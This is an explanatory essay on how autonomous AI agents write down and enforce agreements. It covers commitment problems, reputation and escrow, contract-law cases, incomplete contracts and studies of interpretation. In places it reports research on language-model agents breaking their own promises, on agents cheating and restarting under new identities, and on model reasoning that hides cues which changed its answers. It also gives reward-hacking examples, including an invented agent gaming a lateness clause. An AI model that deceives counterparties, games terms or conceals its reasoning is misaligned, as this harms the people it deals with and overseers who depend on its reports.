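# How autonomous agents write down their agreements: informal notes, legal text, formal contracts and smart contracts

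## What does a contract between autonomous agents have to do?

An autonomous agent is software that negotiates and acts on behalf of a person or a firm. Most such agents now run on a large language model, a system that reads and writes ordinary text. Software has traded for people for decades, but older trading algorithms and auction programs dealt mostly in prices and quantities or followed a hard-coded protocol. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) point out in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* that agents that can use language can agree on much more, such as duties that change over time, what happens if something goes wrong, and how good the work has to be.

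When two agents make a deal, they usually need a record of it. The record might be a line in a chat, a document in legal language, a data structure that a machine can evaluate, or a program that moves the money by itself. To compare these forms, we first need to know why the agents need a record.

Deals of this kind already happen. The trade publication PYMNTS reported in July that agents were negotiating supplier contracts (*Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't*, 2026). Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a smaller but better documented case, in which the company's Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees for a week. The agents struck 186 deals in free text, worth just over $4,000, without going back to their owners for approval. The owners then met and swapped the goods. Unlike strangers whose agents make a deal, they worked in the same office and had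 the organisers' promise that the exchanges would really take place.

Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that confirms an agent's task and the rules it must follow, according to *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relayed a Financial Times report. Such a document settles what an agent may do for its own user, but not what it owes another user's agent.

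### Paying on Monday for work on Friday

In an invented example, agent S agrees to translate 100 pages a week for agent B for four weeks, to publishable quality, at $10 a page. B agrees to pay $1,000 each Monday, and each week's pages are due on Friday.

Suppose a page costs S $6 to produce and is worth $14 to B. If both do as they agreed, each ends the month $1,600 better off. But from Monday to Friday S holds $1,000 it has not yet earned, and S can save $600 by keeping the money and translating nothing. That would be defection, which means breaking an agreement for one's own gain.

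Later payments are not enough to keep S honest, even though cheating in week 1 would mean giving up three more weeks of profit, $1,200 in all, to save $600. No payment follows week 4, so an S that simply maximises profit keeps the last $1,000 and delivers nothing. A buyer who foresees this will not pay in week 4. Week 3 then becomes the last week that counts, and the same reasoning applies to it, then to week 2 and week 1, so B declines to pay even on the first Monday. Both sides lose a deal that would have made them $3,200 between them. S would gain from being able to bind itself but has no way to do so, which is known as the commitment problem.

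Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, describe paying early for a later benefit as exposure to the hold-up problem. Economists often use that term more narrowly, for cases where one side spends money on something useful to only one partner. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, give an example. A supplier can spend $8,000 to adapt a piece of equipment for one customer. The adaptation raises the equipment's value to that customer from $10,000 to $22,000 but is useless to anyone else. The two sides set the price afterwards. Once the supplier has spent the $8,000, the customer can offer $1,000, and the supplier will accept because it would rather lose $7,000 than $8,000. A supplier that expects this will not adapt the equipment.

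So both agents in the translation deal can be at risk. B can lose its Monday payment, and S can lose out if it builds a glossary of B's product names that no other client could use and B then reopens negotiations over the price per page.

Yao and colleagues tested two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on the problem in a one-shot game with these numbers or the same numbers tripled. Without a contract, no seller adapted. When the contract gave the buyer an option to purchase at $15,000 or not at all, the seller adapted in all 288 games. Stating $15,000 as a non-binding reference price had no effect, and neither did an option that the buyer could let lapse in order to name its own price. In an experiment with human subjects that Hoppe and Schmitz published in 2011, however, the option that could lapse raised investment from 41.5% of pairs to 67.2%. They attributed this to the contract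 acting as a benchmark for what each side felt entitled to.

Every agent's prompt included an instruction to maximise profit. When the researchers removed it, investment stayed at zero without a contract and under the lapsing option, so the instruction alone does not seem to explain the result. The result has limits because the prompts spelled out every rule and payoff and no pair played twice. But it suggests that a term will not sway an agent merely because it is written down.

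### Why a promise is not enough

S might not keep a simple promise to deliver. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a public announcement of what they would do in a game, then let them choose in private. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. But the experimenters assigned the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had not chosen to make, and the count includes departures that hurt nobody.

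*When Agents Lie* (2026), a companion experiment by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, removed the first of these doubts by having three models write their own announcements over ten rounds of play. The models broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. A bigger problem for anyone writing a contract is that some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, the game theorist's term for statements that have no direct effect on payoffs and commit nobody. In mixed groups, this difference produced gaps in earnings that lasted from the first round through the tenth. B therefore cannot assume that "I will deliver by Friday" means the same to S as it does to B.

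A promise can also fail without bad intent. *Empty Commitments* (2026) is about agents that promise things their set-up gives them no way to do. For example, an S that cannot start work unprompted might sincerely agree to send pages every Friday.

Human traders have a further reason to keep their word, which is that future customers will hear about it if they don't. This works less well for software that its operator can shut down and start again under another name. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the choice. At each point an agent can carry on honestly, or grab part of the value that customers have entrusted to it and restart with a damaged or blank record. Reputation keeps the agent honest only if

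future business lost + cost of starting again + any deposit forfeited > gain from cheating.

For S, the gain in a given week is $600. If a new account costs a few dollars and attracts customers within days, the left-hand side may be smaller than that. A better reputation raises the value of staying honest, but it also brings in bigger jobs, and so more to run off with.

Reputation scores can also be easy to fake. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registries on the Ethereum blockchain, lets agents post feedback about one another. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements of these registries in which one top-score review was enough to lift the median rated agent over a trust threshold of 90.

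The commitment problem is much milder when an agent has an accountable owner. If S belongs to a translation company with an address and a bank account, B's owner can complain, warn others or sue. Gatta and colleagues accept this; their argument concerns agents with no persistent tie to an accountable person or firm. But an accountable owner doesn't remove the problem, because a lawsuit over $1,000 can easily cost more than it recovers, and the owner's liability still depends on showing what S agreed to.

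Other evidence points towards binding arrangements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in games where each player gains by defecting but all would do better if everyone cooperated. The models consistently defected when they played a game only once. The paper then tested repeated play, reputation, a mediator to whom players could hand their decision, and contracts that attached payments to actions. Contracts and mediation worked best, and repetition helped much less when partners changed.

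### Three jobs

If neither S's word nor its reputation is enough, an outside authority has to deter defection. This authority can be a court, an arbitrator, a platform, a ledger, or a judge model, which is a language model that reads an agreement and decides whether an event falls under it. The authority applies the terms whether or not a party still wants to comply.

The external authority also took no part in the negotiation. Wyse and colleagues ask how it can know what the agents agreed, and answer that a contract is a representation outside both agents, which each can inspect and sign off. Signing off matters because S can dispute notes that B alone keeps. A full chat log is harder to dispute, but it contains every rejected offer along with the accepted one.

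Besides fixing what the parties agreed, someone has to establish what happened and someone has to apply a consequence. ERC-8183, a proposed Ethereum standard for paying agents, illustrates these three jobs. As Gatta and colleagues describe it, a client puts money in escrow, where neither side can spend it. The provider then submits work, and an evaluator determines whether the money goes to the provider or back to the client. In the translation deal, the job description would fix the terms, the evaluator would check the pages, and the release or refund of B's $1,000 would be the consequence.

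Each job can fail while the others go well. An evaluator with a vague description of the work has nothing to check the pages against. A precise description is of little use if the evaluator cannot read the target language. And if S received the $1,000 directly and has already spent it, B may get nothing even after a correct finding against S.

Establishing what happened can be difficult because both parties may know a fact that neither can prove. A fact is verifiable if a party can prove it to the outside authority. A contract term that depends on an unverifiable fact may be unenforceable even if its meaning is clear. In the equipment game, the buyer can see whether the seller adapted the unit, but no court can verify it, so the parties cannot make the price depend on it.

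### Interpreting early or late

Wyse and colleagues, who built CT-Bench, a test of agent contracts, describe a range of forms from scribbles on a napkin to code. At the informal end, a note or chat message records the main points in a few words and leaves the reader to work out the rest. Legal text adds definitions, exceptions and remedies in language familiar to lawyers and courts. A formal contract states the terms in a notation with exact evaluation rules, so a given record of events yields one answer. A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that holds assets and moves them when its coded conditions are met. A smart legal contract is a legally binding agreement written at least partly in code.

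Somebody has to interpret the deal in every one of these forms, but the forms differ in when this happens. S and B could decide at signing that "Friday" means 23:59 in London and that a late page earns $8 instead of $10. A machine then needs only the page's arrival time to calculate the payment. Or they could write "by Friday" and let whoever settles the dispute decide what a few hours' delay should cost. Deciding what a term means for a particular case when the term is applied is called reinterpretation.

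Early interpretation lets S and B know the penalty for lateness before they commit, but they have to anticipate lateness and choose a number that will still seem sensible if the pages are late. Late interpretation lets a judge decide using the actual facts, but S and B sign without knowing exactly what they have agreed to, and two judges may read the same words differently.

Some arrangements fall in between. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a scheme in which the parties can send a question of judgement to a procedure they fix at signing, such as a particular model with a particular prompt, and treat its verdict as the truth. They then know how the question will be decided, but not what the verdict will be.

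### Week 3

On Monday of week 3, B pays $1,000 as agreed. By the Friday deadline, 80 pages have arrived, five of them with wrong terminology. The other 20 arrive on Saturday.

Nobody disputes 75 of the pages, which account for $750. The 20 pages that arrived a day late account for $200, and the five faulty ones for $50. S and B still have to settle what, if anything, S owes for the late pages, and whether the five faulty pages count as "publishable quality".

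Lateness is easy to measure by comparing the arrival time with the deadline, but S and B never agreed on a penalty for a late page. Their contract is therefore incomplete, meaning that it does not cover every situation that can arise. A contingency clause, a term that applies only if a stated event occurs, could have set the amount of the penalty.

Quality is harder to assess. Wrong terminology might mean a product name that an editor could correct in two minutes, or a mistranslated warning that makes a safety manual unusable. Two competent translators could disagree about whether the same page was fit to publish. Somebody has to decide, but S and B have not said who, and the next $1,000 is due on Monday.

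## What does an informal agreement leave its reader to work out?

S and B could record their whole deal in one line of chat:

*S translates 100 pp/wk for B, 4 wks, publishable quality, due Fri. $10/pp, B pays $1,000 each Mon.*

The two agents might need nothing more than this line, but a judge who has to apply it to week 3 would first need to know exactly when the deadline falls. Pages that arrive at 2 a.m. on Saturday in London arrive at 6 p.m. on Friday in California, and software has no office whose local time would determine which one counts.

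The judge also needs a standard of quality, because "publishable" could mean ready for the printer or ready for a copy-editor. The note sets no penalty for lateness, so B could ask for the full $200 back and S could offer nothing. It is also unclear whether B may withhold the next $1,000 until they agree. "Page" could mean a page of the English original or of the German translation. German translations usually run longer, so S has less to do if the parties count German pages.

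Before reaching any of this, the judge has to decide whether so short a note binds anyone at all.

### A farm sold on a restaurant slip

On 20 December 1952, W. O. Lucy took a bottle of whiskey into A. H. Zehmer's restaurant in Virginia and asked about Zehmer's 471.6-acre farm, which he had tried to buy before. After some drinks and a long argument about whether Lucy had the money, Zehmer wrote on the back of a guest check that he and his wife agreed to sell "the Ferguson Farm complete for $50,000.00, title satisfactory to buyer". Both Zehmers signed. When Lucy tried to complete the purchase, Zehmer replied that he had never meant to sell. He later testified that he had been drunk and had only wanted to call Lucy's bluff.

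In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia ruled that the Zehmers had to go through with the sale. Lucy and Zehmer had discussed the deal for at least forty minutes before the signing. Lucy had made Zehmer rewrite a first draft that began with "I", because Mrs Zehmer had to sign too, and the agreement provided for a check of the title. Zehmer told his wife it was a joke, but he whispered it so that Lucy would not hear. The judges thought he had been serious, and added that the agreement would have been binding even if he had been secretly joking.

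Lawyers call this the objective theory of contract. People are bound by what a reasonable person would take their words and conduct to mean, whatever they privately intended. Even slight conduct can be enough. Irwin Mitchell's *WhatsApp messages can be valid contracts* reports that a Canadian appeal court in 2024 accepted a thumbs-up reaction as confirmation of a contract.

According to the Virginia judges, one of the theory's limits is that a private meaning counts if the other side knows about it. They also found that Lucy had believed the sale was real, noting that he brought in his brother as a partner the next day and then hired a lawyer to examine the title.

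Zehmer's slip gave no date for the handover and left its reader to work out what "complete" covered. According to Lucy, Zehmer had explained it as "everything there", which came to three heifers. The parties disagreed about whether there was a sale at all, not about the heifers.

### When a court fills a gap and when it gives up

Once a court decides that a note is a contract, it can fill some of the gaps. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law that Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reprints in part, the court adds a reasonable term where the parties left out an essential one. For example, the seller has a reasonable time to deliver if they set no date, and the buyer owes a reasonable price if they set none for goods.

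CALI's *Which Promises are Enforced?*, an open casebook, compares the terms a court supplies to the default margins in a word processor, which apply unless the user changes them. A court can use one default for everybody, or try to work out what these particular parties would have agreed if they had thought of the problem. According to the Restatement's commentary, a court should choose a term that fits community standards of fairness rather than reconstruct imaginary bargaining. This helps with software agents because the judge need not guess how S and B would have bargained over a late page.

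English judges have also enforced agreements recorded in very little detail. *Jaevee Homes Limited v Mr Steve Fincham* (2025), a summary by Keating Chambers, the barristers' chambers that represented the contractor, concerns a demolition job arranged over WhatsApp. The High Court held that the messages formed a contract and that the parties did not need to agree on the duration, start date or payment terms for it to exist. It read the messages as allowing one invoice a month, so it upheld three of the contractor's four invoices and rejected the other, which was the second in one month. Kennedys point out in *The WhatsApp contract* that a 1996 statute can supply payment terms when a construction contract lacks them.

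Some agreements are too vague for a court to enforce. Davis's *Contracts in United States Common Law* reproduces the Restatement's test, under which the terms must allow a court to tell that someone has broken the agreement and to choose a suitable remedy. CALI's casebook includes a 1911 promise that was too vague, in which an architect offered a draftsman named Varney $5 more a week and, at the new year, "a fair share of my profits". The architect dismissed Varney in November. New York's highest court refused to award Varney any profits, because a fair share could be anything from a token sum to a large part of them, depending on who estimated it.

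The same judges did not object to the word "fair" itself. They explained that a fair price for goods means the market price, and that witnesses who know the market can testify to it. They also accepted that someone who has already worked under a vague promise can claim the reasonable value of the work. So whether a court can apply a vague term depends largely on whether it can measure the term against something outside the agreement.

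Judges can disagree about whether an agreement that leaves a price open is binding. *KSY Juice Blends v Citrosuco* concerned 3,600 tonnes of an orange-juice by-product for which the parties had fixed only part of the price. The High Court held that the open part was a mere agreement to agree, but in 2025 the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling and implied a reasonable or market price (Gowling WLG, *Agreement with open price clause upheld by Court of Appeal*). The appeal judges relied on the parties' earlier agreements and on industry norms (Hill Dickinson, *Court of Appeal implies term as to price of additional product*, 2025).

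S and B's note would probably pass. Its quantity, price and weekly date are enough to show that, on most readings of "Friday", 20 pages came late. If the hour mattered, the judge could look at weeks 1 and 2. The Restatement gives great weight to repeated performance that the other side accepted without objection, so if B had twice taken pages at 11 p.m. without complaint, it would struggle to argue that the deadline was 5 p.m. The note names no remedy, so the judge would usually award damages for the loss that the breach caused. S might owe almost nothing if a Saturday delivery did B little harm, but far more if it made B miss a slot at the printer's and S could have foreseen that.

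"Publishable quality" is harder to work out than a market price but easier than a fair share of profits. Trade customs may settle what it means. In one of the Restatement's examples, a contract for horsemeat scraps requires "minimum 50% protein", but both sides know that their trade accepts 49.5% as 50%, so the court reads the contract that way. If publishers and translators have a similar tolerance for slips in terminology, a judge can apply it to the five faulty pages.

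### Two ships named Peerless

Sometimes there is no such custom and the words fit two things equally well. *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), a Court of Exchequer case, concerned a sale of 125 bales of cotton "to arrive ex Peerless" from Bombay. Two ships named *Peerless* had left Bombay, one in October and one in December. The seller offered cotton from the December ship. The buyers refused it and pleaded that they had meant the October one.

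The seller's barrister argued that a private intention is no use "unless stated at the time of the contract", which is close to the rule under which Zehmer later lost. But "Peerless" had two natural meanings, where Zehmer's words had only one. One judge compared the case to a sale of wine from a particular estate where two estates share the name. The court found for the buyers and gave no reasons. The phrase textbooks attach to the case, no *consensus ad idem* (meeting of minds), comes from the buyers' barrister. Because the case ended at the pleadings, nobody proved that the two sides had meant different ships.

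The Restatement has since turned the problem into a rule:

- If both sides gave a term the same meaning, that meaning governs.
- If their meanings differed, and only one side knew or had reason to know of the difference, the other side's meaning governs.
- In any other case neither meaning binds, and there may be no contract.

*Joyner v. Adams*, a North Carolina appeal from 1987 that Open Casebook also reprints, shows how the rule works on an ordinary clause. A developer owed extra rent unless he finished developing a site by a set date. The landlord thought this meant constructing buildings, while the developer thought it meant preparing lots with water and sewer lines, ready for construction. The dispute was over $93,695.75. The trial judge found that the two had meant different things and ruled against the developer on the ground that he had drafted the clause.

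The appeal court sent the case back. Reading a clause against its drafter makes sense when one side chose the words and the other had little say. Here, both parties were experienced and had studied the clause closely, and nothing showed who had chosen its wording. The trial judge should have asked whether either party had reason to know what the other meant.

### Whose understanding counts when software wrote the note?

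Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents* (2026), imagines a buyer's bot and a supplier's bot that close a deal overnight. Months later something goes wrong, the wording is ambiguous, and a lawyer wants to know what the other side's agent had assumed. Lawyers routinely ask human negotiators this question. In *Joyner*, for example, both sides testified about what they had meant, and the landlord produced three memoranda from the negotiations.

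Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that contract law has never treated intent as an inner mental state, and their main example is *Lucy v. Zehmer*. They conclude that an agent's message can form a contract even if no mind produced it, as long as the law can attribute the message to someone who can bear responsibility. Zhai (2026), in *Autonomous systems*, likewise concludes that existing contract law is adequate without a special regime.

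The objective theory of contract, which judges agreement by outward words and conduct, works well for deciding whom a deal binds. Hoffman notes that a uniform statute adopted by 49 American states already allows electronic agents to form a contract that no person has reviewed. But the theory does not settle what the deal requires of the parties. Hoffman replies to Gervais and Nay that these are separate questions, and that courts consider what people actually thought more often than the theory suggests. The judges in *Lucy v. Zehmer* asked what Lucy believed, and when a contract's wording is ambiguous, courts sometimes ask what the particular parties understood.

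Asking the agents' owners what a disputed term means may not help either. Gervais and Nay had two agents negotiate a software licence 100 times with broad goals and no templates. Every session ended in agreement, and the agents came up with provisions that neither side's instructions contained. An owner may therefore have had no understanding of a disputed term at the time of the deal, having never seen it. Gervais and Nay treat this as a reason to hold owners to the outcome, since they chose to delegate. That seems a sensible way to allocate risk, but it doesn't help a judge decide which of two meanings binds the owner.

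Hoffman distinguishes two kinds of record that people tend to treat as a single log of an agent's reasoning. A *provenance record* covers what the agent did: its instructions, its authority, the tools it used and the commitments it made, all with times and signatures. Companies are building these, and Hoffman thinks the problem is well on its way to being solved. A *fidelity record* would be a trustworthy account of why the agent did it, and Hoffman doubts that one exists for most current models.

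A model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer. Hoffman cites 2025 Anthropic research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged planted cues in only about a quarter of the cases where they had changed its answer. That model is now well out of date, and newer ones may disclose such cues more often, but Hoffman warns that incentives can also lead models to leave reasoning out of the visible text.

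Questioning the agent afterwards is less reliable than questioning a human witness. If someone asks B's agent in week 3 what it meant by "publishable", it composes a new answer, and it may compose a different one tomorrow. A human witness can lie or misremember, but they at least had a belief at the time. Running the agent a hundred times on the original chat and counting the answers would be more informative, though it would show how the model tends to read the word, not what happened on the night of the deal.

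Hoffman doubts that even the reasoning trace yields anything "obviously probative". This seems too strong for text written before the signing. Suppose B's log from that night contains the line "publishable = uses our product names". Even if the line doesn't reveal what caused B's agent to accept the deal, it predates the quarrel and is some evidence that B's side was working with that reading, much as the memoranda were in *Joyner*. An answer that B's agent writes in week 3, when B has $50 to gain from one reading, has neither advantage.

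### An ambiguous word between strangers

Suppose the five faulty pages use the standard industry names for the parts of a machine, but B wanted its own product names. S's agent took "publishable quality" to mean a correct and fluent translation, while B's agent took it to mean text that could go straight into B's manual. Both readings are reasonable, and the two agents had no earlier dealings that could help settle which one applies.

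Under Gervais and Nay's approach, the judge asks what a reasonable person would take the words to mean. If translators generally follow a client's product names only when the client supplies a list, that custom may decide the matter. Without a custom, the judge has little evidence to use. There are no earlier agreements like those that helped the Court of Appeal in the orange-juice case, and the pages from weeks 1 and 2 don't help if they contained no product names. Hoffman worries that agents will often be in this position, with no custom or history of dealings to settle which of two meanings applies, and that the Peerless problem will then become a practical one. Hoffman concedes that it may still be rare, because most contracts never produce a dispute of this kind.

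The judge can still ask whether either side had reason to know what the other meant, and a provenance record can help answer that. If B's agent posted a list of product names in the chat before the deal, S had reason to know B's meaning, and B's reading wins unless B also had reason to know that S read the phrase differently. The judge can decide this without settling what went on inside either model, so Gervais and Nay's view is stronger here than Hoffman's doubts suggest.

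If no such message exists, a perfect fidelity record might not help. If it showed that both agents had privately settled on the same meaning, that meaning would govern. In this example, though, it would only prove that they had meant different things, which is what the buyers pleaded in *Raffles*.

Hoffman also drafts a clause under which the parties agree not to use prompts, logs or reasoning traces to interpret their deal. The clause would spare S and B an argument about what their agents were thinking, but it would also exclude prompts that might show what each agent had reason to know.

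With neither meaning binding, a judge could treat the whole deal as void, as in *Raffles*. S could then still claim the reasonable value of its pages, on the principle from Varney's case. But after three weeks of work, the judge might well leave the rest of the deal standing and reject only the claim that depends on the disputed words. The landlord's claim in *Joyner* would end the same way if she could not show that the developer had reason to know her meaning. B has already paid and wants $50 back, so B has to prove that the five pages broke the agreement, and would probably lose. If the note had set payment after delivery, S would be the one asking a court for $50, and the same ambiguity could count against S.

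## What does detailed legal drafting settle, and what does it leave open?

A lawyer, or an agent that drafts like one, could replace the one-line note with these terms:

1. A *page* is 250 words of the English text. S *delivers* a page when it uploads the page to B's folder. The deadline is 23:59 in London each Friday.
2. S owes B $2 for each page it delivers after the deadline. B deducts the sum from its next payment.
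3. A page is of *publishable quality* if it uses the product names in B's List and a printer could run it without further editing. If a page falls short, S has two days from B's notice to correct it, and owes B $10 if it does not.

These terms settle most of the questions from week 3. Saturday's 20 pages are late wherever the agents' servers are, and S owes $40 for them. If the five faulty pages lack names that are on the List, S must correct them within two days or pay $50, whatever either agent privately meant by "publishable".

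But each clause creates a question that didn't arise under the note. S might try to upload at 23:50 on Friday and find B's folder full. It is unclear whether B can claim only the $2 for a late page or can also claim for a missed slot at the printer's. In week 4, B has no next payment to deduct anything from. And a strict reader of "without further editing" could reject a page over a missing comma.

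Together, the second and third clauses also give S a reason to submit unfinished work. If S admits that it is running late and delivers 20 finished pages on Saturday, it pays $40, but if it uploads 20 rough drafts at 23:58 on Friday, waits for B's notice and finishes them over the weekend, it pays nothing.

Long contracts have many more places where this can happen. *Designing Cost-Effective Litigation Through Contract Structure* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) gives the example of a dispute between Hewlett Packard and Sky Broadcasting over an intricate outsourcing contract and several related agreements. The outcome depended partly on how provisions in these documents fitted together. The trial lasted nearly a year, and the court's opinion ran to 468 pages.

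### Why no contract covers everything

A complete contingent contract would state, in enforceable terms, what each side must do and receive in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, collect the reasons why such contracts are routinely impossible to write. One of their examples is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise lists no exceptions, though the parties presumably did not intend to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

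Some gaps exist because nobody thought of the event, as with the full folder, and others because the parties thought of it but decided a clause wasn't worth writing. A party may also keep quiet on purpose. If S expects to be short of capacity in week 3, it may avoid asking for a lenient lateness clause because the request would warn B.

Other gaps involve unverifiable facts. *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis 2006) quotes the economist Oliver Hart, who used his own book as an example. Anyone could read the book and judge its quality, but Hart and the publisher would have struggled to prove in court whether it met a set standard, so the royalties depended on sales instead. Hart and John Moore, whose 1988 paper is a standard reference for the theory, assumed that parties leave unverifiable facts out of their contracts.

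Scott and Triantis think this draws the line too sharply. Even when a contract specifies a part exactly 0.0025 inches wide, a court relies on each side's evidence to decide which version is more likely, rather than measuring the part itself. On that view, S and B can each bring an experienced translator to prove or disprove "publishable quality", though this may not be worth doing over $50.

If a contract doesn't cover a situation, someone still has to decide what happens. Hart, Moore and Sanford Grossman argued that the purpose of ownership is to settle who decides. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise the result as follows: an asset should belong to the party whose decisions, where the contract doesn't specify them, affect the joint profit more. Suppose S compiles a glossary that makes B's translations faster and better, and no clause can specify how much care S should take. If B owns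 the glossary, B can take it to a cheaper translator, so S has little reason to compile it well. If S owns it, B has to keep dealing with S to benefit from it.

Adding a precise clause can make things worse. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for a task that's easy to measure can draw effort away from one that isn't. For example, teachers paid by test scores may neglect what the tests don't cover. Lateness is much easier to measure than quality, so a late penalty of $8 a page instead of $2 might get B more pages on Friday but lower their quality.

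Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly aim to compare contracts with reward functions, the formulas that score outcomes for a machine-learning system. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that earned points and never finish the race. S's rough drafts on Friday night are a similar case. Both times, the written terms left out something their author wanted, and the agent did well by the terms as written. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, whose designers also have difficulty turning complex human values into a reward at all.

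A contract also has implied terms, which a reward function lacks. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its path, but a human mover whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around it, because she reads the contract as including a duty not to break things. Courts and customs supply that duty and penalise its breach. A judge could supply a similar term for B by holding that a page of gibberish doesn't count as a page, so that S's Friday upload was not a delivery. S and B can therefore rely on a short contract as long as S's agent anticipates the terms that a judge would add, or B can hold somebody responsible when it doesn't.

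### Paying at the drafting stage or at the dispute stage

Lawyers call a speed limit of 55 miles an hour a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate matter, so a rule can be simple, like a deadline of "Friday, 23:59", or complicated, like a table of 20 penalties for different delays.

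Scott and Triantis apply this to contracts. They compare an obligation to deliver a widget weighing ten pounds with an obligation to deliver one of "merchantable quality". In the first case, the court only has to choose between competing evidence about weight. In the second, it must also decide whether weight matters, and how much, compared with everything else that might make a widget saleable. By using the vaguer term, the parties save work at the front end, when they draft, but leave it for the back end, when they litigate.

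Suppose that B's lateness clause costs $50 to draft, and that a dispute over lateness would cost the two sides $200 in time and fees. Without the clause there is a 20% chance of such a dispute during the month; with it, 5%. The expected saving is

(0.20 − 0.05) × $200 = $30,

so S and B should leave the gap. If a dispute would cost $400, the saving is $60 and the clause is worth writing. If B reuses the clause in 50 similar deals, it costs $1 a deal and easily pays for itself in either case.

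This test includes only the cost of disputes. Scott and Triantis also include the effect on behaviour, which is the reason for having a contract. If the threat of a $40 deduction makes S finish on time, and the expected benefit to B is $25, the clause is worth $55 even when a dispute would cost only $200.

Vague terms are cheaper overall more often than one might expect, because the parties pay for drafting every time but pay for a dispute only if something goes wrong and they fail to settle. In a University of Missouri database of 24,965 contracts, Scott and Triantis found that about 17% contained "best efforts" and 53% contained "reasonable".

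They suggest precise wording where the right measure is unlikely to change with events, and vague wording where a court will know more in hindsight than the parties do at signing. That favors a precise Friday deadline and probably a vague quality standard, since how much a wrong term matters depends on the document. S and B could keep "publishable quality" vague and still reduce the cost of a dispute by agreeing in advance which of them has to prove it.

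### Which evidence may the judge use?

Courts have rules that keep disputes over written contracts short. *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) describes the main American ones. Under the plain-meaning rule, a judge who finds only one reasonable reading of the words applies that reading. The parol evidence rule stops a party from using earlier messages or drafts to contradict a final written contract, although the judge may use them to resolve an ambiguity.

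Courts disagree about how to tell whether a contract is ambiguous. Some follow a "hard" version of the parol evidence rule and may look only at the document, while others follow a "soft" version and first allow some inquiry into whether words that look clear really are.

Suppose B's List omits a product name that B's agent had posted in the chat before signing. Under the one-line note, that message could have won B the argument. Under the new contract, S can reply that the List is complete, and a hard court may accept that without looking at the chat. B gained certainty by writing the List, but may be unable to use its best evidence about anything the List omits.

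Some courts look at context even when the parties have tried to exclude it. Schwartz and Scott (2010) object in *Contract Interpretation Redux* that this restricts the parties' freedom while claiming to protect it. Their objection is persuasive when two firms knew what they were excluding, but weaker when an agent copied the exclusion from boilerplate that no owner read.

If the wording remains ambiguous, a court may also interpret it against the party that drafted it, as the trial judge in *Joyner* did. This helps policyholders, because insurers write the policies, but it helps little if S's and B's agents wrote the contract together.

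Courts can disagree about what a detailed definition plainly covers. Solan and colleagues discuss a case in which a truck that had carried scrap metal delivered cattle feed with metal fragments in it. The haulier's insurance excluded pollution, which the policy defined as any "solid, liquid, gaseous or thermal irritant or contaminant". A federal court in Kansas held in 2007 that the wording was unambiguous and applied it to the metal. The Supreme Court of Illinois had earlier considered such definitions potentially limitless and confined the pollution exclusion to what people ordinarily call environmental pollution.

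### How far readers overestimate agreement

All of these doctrines require a judge to decide whether words have more than one reasonable meaning, usually by consulting their own sense of English. Solan and colleagues tested how reliable that sense is.

Researchers approached 120 people queuing at a concession stand in a park and gave each one a story about an insurance claim. In one story, workers developed a lung disease after inhaling contaminated sand, and readers had to say whether pollution had caused it. In the other, dynamite at a ski lodge shook a neighbour's house, and readers had to say whether "earth movement" had caused the damage. They answered yes, no or can't decide, then estimated how many people out of 100 would give the same answer. The researchers later gave the same stories to 64 judges at a conference.

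| Readers | Question | Yes | No | Can't decide | Average overestimate of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 laypeople | Pollution? | 45.0% | 41.7% | 13.3% | 19.4 points |
| 60 laypeople | Earth movement? | 40.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 23.5 points |
| 33 judges | Pollution? | 12.1% | 60.6% | 27.3% | 25.9 points |
| 31 judges | Earth movement? | 22.6% | 71.0% | 6.5% | 15.0 points |

For judges, the last column compares their estimates with the answers of other judges. Laypeople split almost evenly on pollution, but both sides thought they were in the majority. Those who said yes expected 60.5% to agree with them, and those who said no expected 63.4%. Laypeople's answers didn't differ significantly depending on whether a yes meant that the insurer had to pay or that it didn't.

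The judges agreed with one another more than the laypeople did. On the earth movement question, judges in the majority estimated the size of that majority almost exactly. But the four judges who thought the sand was pollution were in the minority, and on average they expected about 70% of judges to agree with them.

These are small groups, and the researchers chose terms that had divided real courts. Most events fall clearly inside or outside a contract's words. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, ran a broader version with 1,380 participants and 25 insurance terms. In the scenarios designed to be controversial, they overestimated agreement by about 15 points on average.

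Unlike the earlier study, this one explained each term to readers. One policy covered wind damage, defined as "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph". In one scenario, a strong wind drove waves into a house. The definition settles how strong the wind must be, but the reader still has to decide whether damage by waves is damage "from" wind. In scenarios that the researchers thought fell plainly outside the policy, only 72% of answers were no.

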